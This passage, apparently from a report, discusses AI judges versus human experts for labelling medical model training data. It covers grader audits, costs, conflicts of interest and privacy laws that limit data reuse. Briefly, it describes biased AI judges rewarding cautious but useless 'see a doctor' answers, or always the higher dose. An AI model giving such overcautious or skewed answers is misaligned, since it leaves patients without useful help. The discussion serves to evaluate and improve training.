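*JHealthBench-L* is a practical model for such an audit. After disagreements between two physicians' labels had been settled, the researchers compared nine candidate graders with those labels, using the physicians' agreement with each other as the benchmark. They excluded any grader that gave the same grade on fewer than 90 percent of items across three attempts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, goes further by pairing a general AI grader with a second one trained under physicians' supervision.

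A developer should also read the 40 disagreements in the example above, not just count them. A preference for shorter answers would do little harm. But if the AI judge always chose the higher dose, training on its labels would teach the main model that error, and the 90 percent score would not reveal it. Developers should repeat the audit whenever they change the judge or start using it on a new kind of case.

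### The argument for human experts only

Khalpey and colleagues take the strictest position. According to IntuitionLabs' *RLHF Pipeline for Clinical LLMs* (2025), a guide from an AI consultancy, they argue that only feedback from real human experts, not simulated or AI-generated feedback, can effectively address bias and poor quality in medical models. IntuitionLabs adds that simulated feedback can build in spurious rules. For example, an AI judge that always rewards advice to see a doctor would favour cautious but useless answers, possibly without anyone noticing until patients complained.

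The argument for human feedback is strongest for deciding what counts as a good answer. If nobody with medical knowledge has checked an AI judge's standards, more labels from it will only spread those standards further. The argument is weaker for individual labels. The HealthBench results suggest that a model can apply physicians' criteria about as well as another physician can, and experts have biases too. *Application of artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnosis, therapy, and prognosis*, a 2026 review, also cites work in which AI feedback improved summaries of radiologists' findings. This is a narrow task, but the result counts against the claim that only human feedback can help.

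Physicians are not always the best human judges. Being a licensed cardiologist, for example, does little to help someone predict which explanation of a blood thinner will confuse an 80-year-old. *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems* recommends that clinicians assess whether an answer is medically valid, and that patients and caregivers assess whether they can understand it.

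### What AI feedback can replace

AI feedback is most useful when many judgments are needed. *RLAIF vs RLHF* (2026), by the data-labelling vendor OpenTrain AI, concludes that AI feedback can often replace people in large-scale comparison and critique, but that developers repeatedly have problems when they treat the AI's judgments as the truth. OpenTrain AI has an interest in selling human labels, but the distinction fits the evidence from HealthBench.

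The savings are potentially huge. IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI's early work in 2019 used about 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a simple style and about 60,000 to teach it to summarise. Current methods may need fewer. Suppose a physician spends three minutes on each comparison and costs $150 an hour:

| Method | Physician hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One physician judges each of 60,000 pairs | 3,000 | $450,000 |
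| Three physicians judge each pair | 9,000 | $1.35 million |
| AI judges all the pairs at two cents each | 0 | $1,200 |
| AI judges all the pairs and three physicians each audit 400 | 60 | $10,200 |

The last option costs about 2 percent as much as having one physician judge everything. It is reasonable for wording, tone and routine questions, but rash for topics where the audit contains only a few cases.

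Experts can also write the rules and leave a model to apply them. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model drafts grading criteria and physicians revise them. The researchers turn the physicians' standards into general principles, which a model uses to write criteria for new questions. Each hour of a physician's time therefore influences far more training examples. A mistaken principle also affects more examples, so the physicians should check a sample of the new criteria.

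An AI judge can't supply the recorded approval that a sign-off law requires, however accurate it becomes. It also can't set a reference standard if a regulator or test protocol requires qualified people to do so. A developer that used AI labels for that standard would be measuring how well one model agrees with another.

### What limits the supply of expert judgments

Expert judgments take time as well as money. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. The Health-SCORE project needed only two experts for several weeks, but they checked how a set of criteria had been grouped, which is much less work than writing criteria from scratch. *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems* attributes the limited use of human feedback in health care to the complexity of medical decisions, strict regulation and the difficulty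 of coordinating experts.

#### Conflicts of interest

The easiest experts to recruit often work for the company whose model they judge, as in Doctronic's pilot and Medicare's WISeR programme. None of the data rules above bars them from labelling. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases that could affect health and safety, which could include a reviewer's financial interest, although it doesn't mention financial interests explicitly.

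A licence gives some protection, since a physician who approves dangerous treatment may answer to a medical board. It gives much less when the physician only compares two invented answers, because there is no patient to complain. A developer could instead pay outside experts to judge a random sample of answers without knowing which system wrote each one, then compare their choices with its staff's.

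AI judges can have a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, and an OpenAI product scored highest on it. That is a reason to want a second grader, though it doesn't make the result wrong. When the grader and the model it grades come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports how the model ranks under another grader.

#### Client confidentiality

A lawyer's corrections to an AI-drafted brief would be excellent training data, but they usually contain a client's facts and strategy. California's SB 574 will restrict who can access an AI system that holds this information. A law firm could perhaps train a private model on its own lawyers' edits, but it could not simply send them to an outside developer. Even a private model might reveal one client's information while drafting for another.

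Removing names doesn't always hide a client's identity, because a rare injury or an unusual contract can still reveal it. *PrivMedChat* uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. This makes it harder to extract a particular person's data. Differential privacy doesn't give the developer permission to use the data, and too much noise can make the model worse.

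#### Limits on reusing patient data

Some insurance laws restrict what a company may use patient data for, however it protects the data. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas Legislature's research staff, summarises Maryland's HB 820. Under that law, an insurer that uses an AI tool to review whether care is necessary may not use patient data for any purpose beyond that review.

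If a physician overrules the tool's recommendation to refuse a knee operation, the correction is valuable because it shows the tool's mistake along with the patient's history. The insurer would clearly go beyond the review if it sold the file to a company that builds diagnostic software. The summary of the law doesn't settle whether the insurer could use the file to improve the same review tool. The insurer could argue that the purpose was unchanged, but the patient could answer that the review ended with the decision.

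As IntuitionLabs explains, federal privacy law also lets companies use identifiable health information for training only by a permitted route, such as the patient's authorisation, a review board's waiver, or a limited data set under a data use agreement. An insurer in Maryland could meet one of these conditions and still break the state's rule on what the data may be used for.

Developers can avoid most of these restrictions by paying experts to judge invented cases. But people who invent cases usually include the important facts, and missing facts caused the most disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. A model trained only on such complete cases may therefore get little training in detecting what a real patient has left out.
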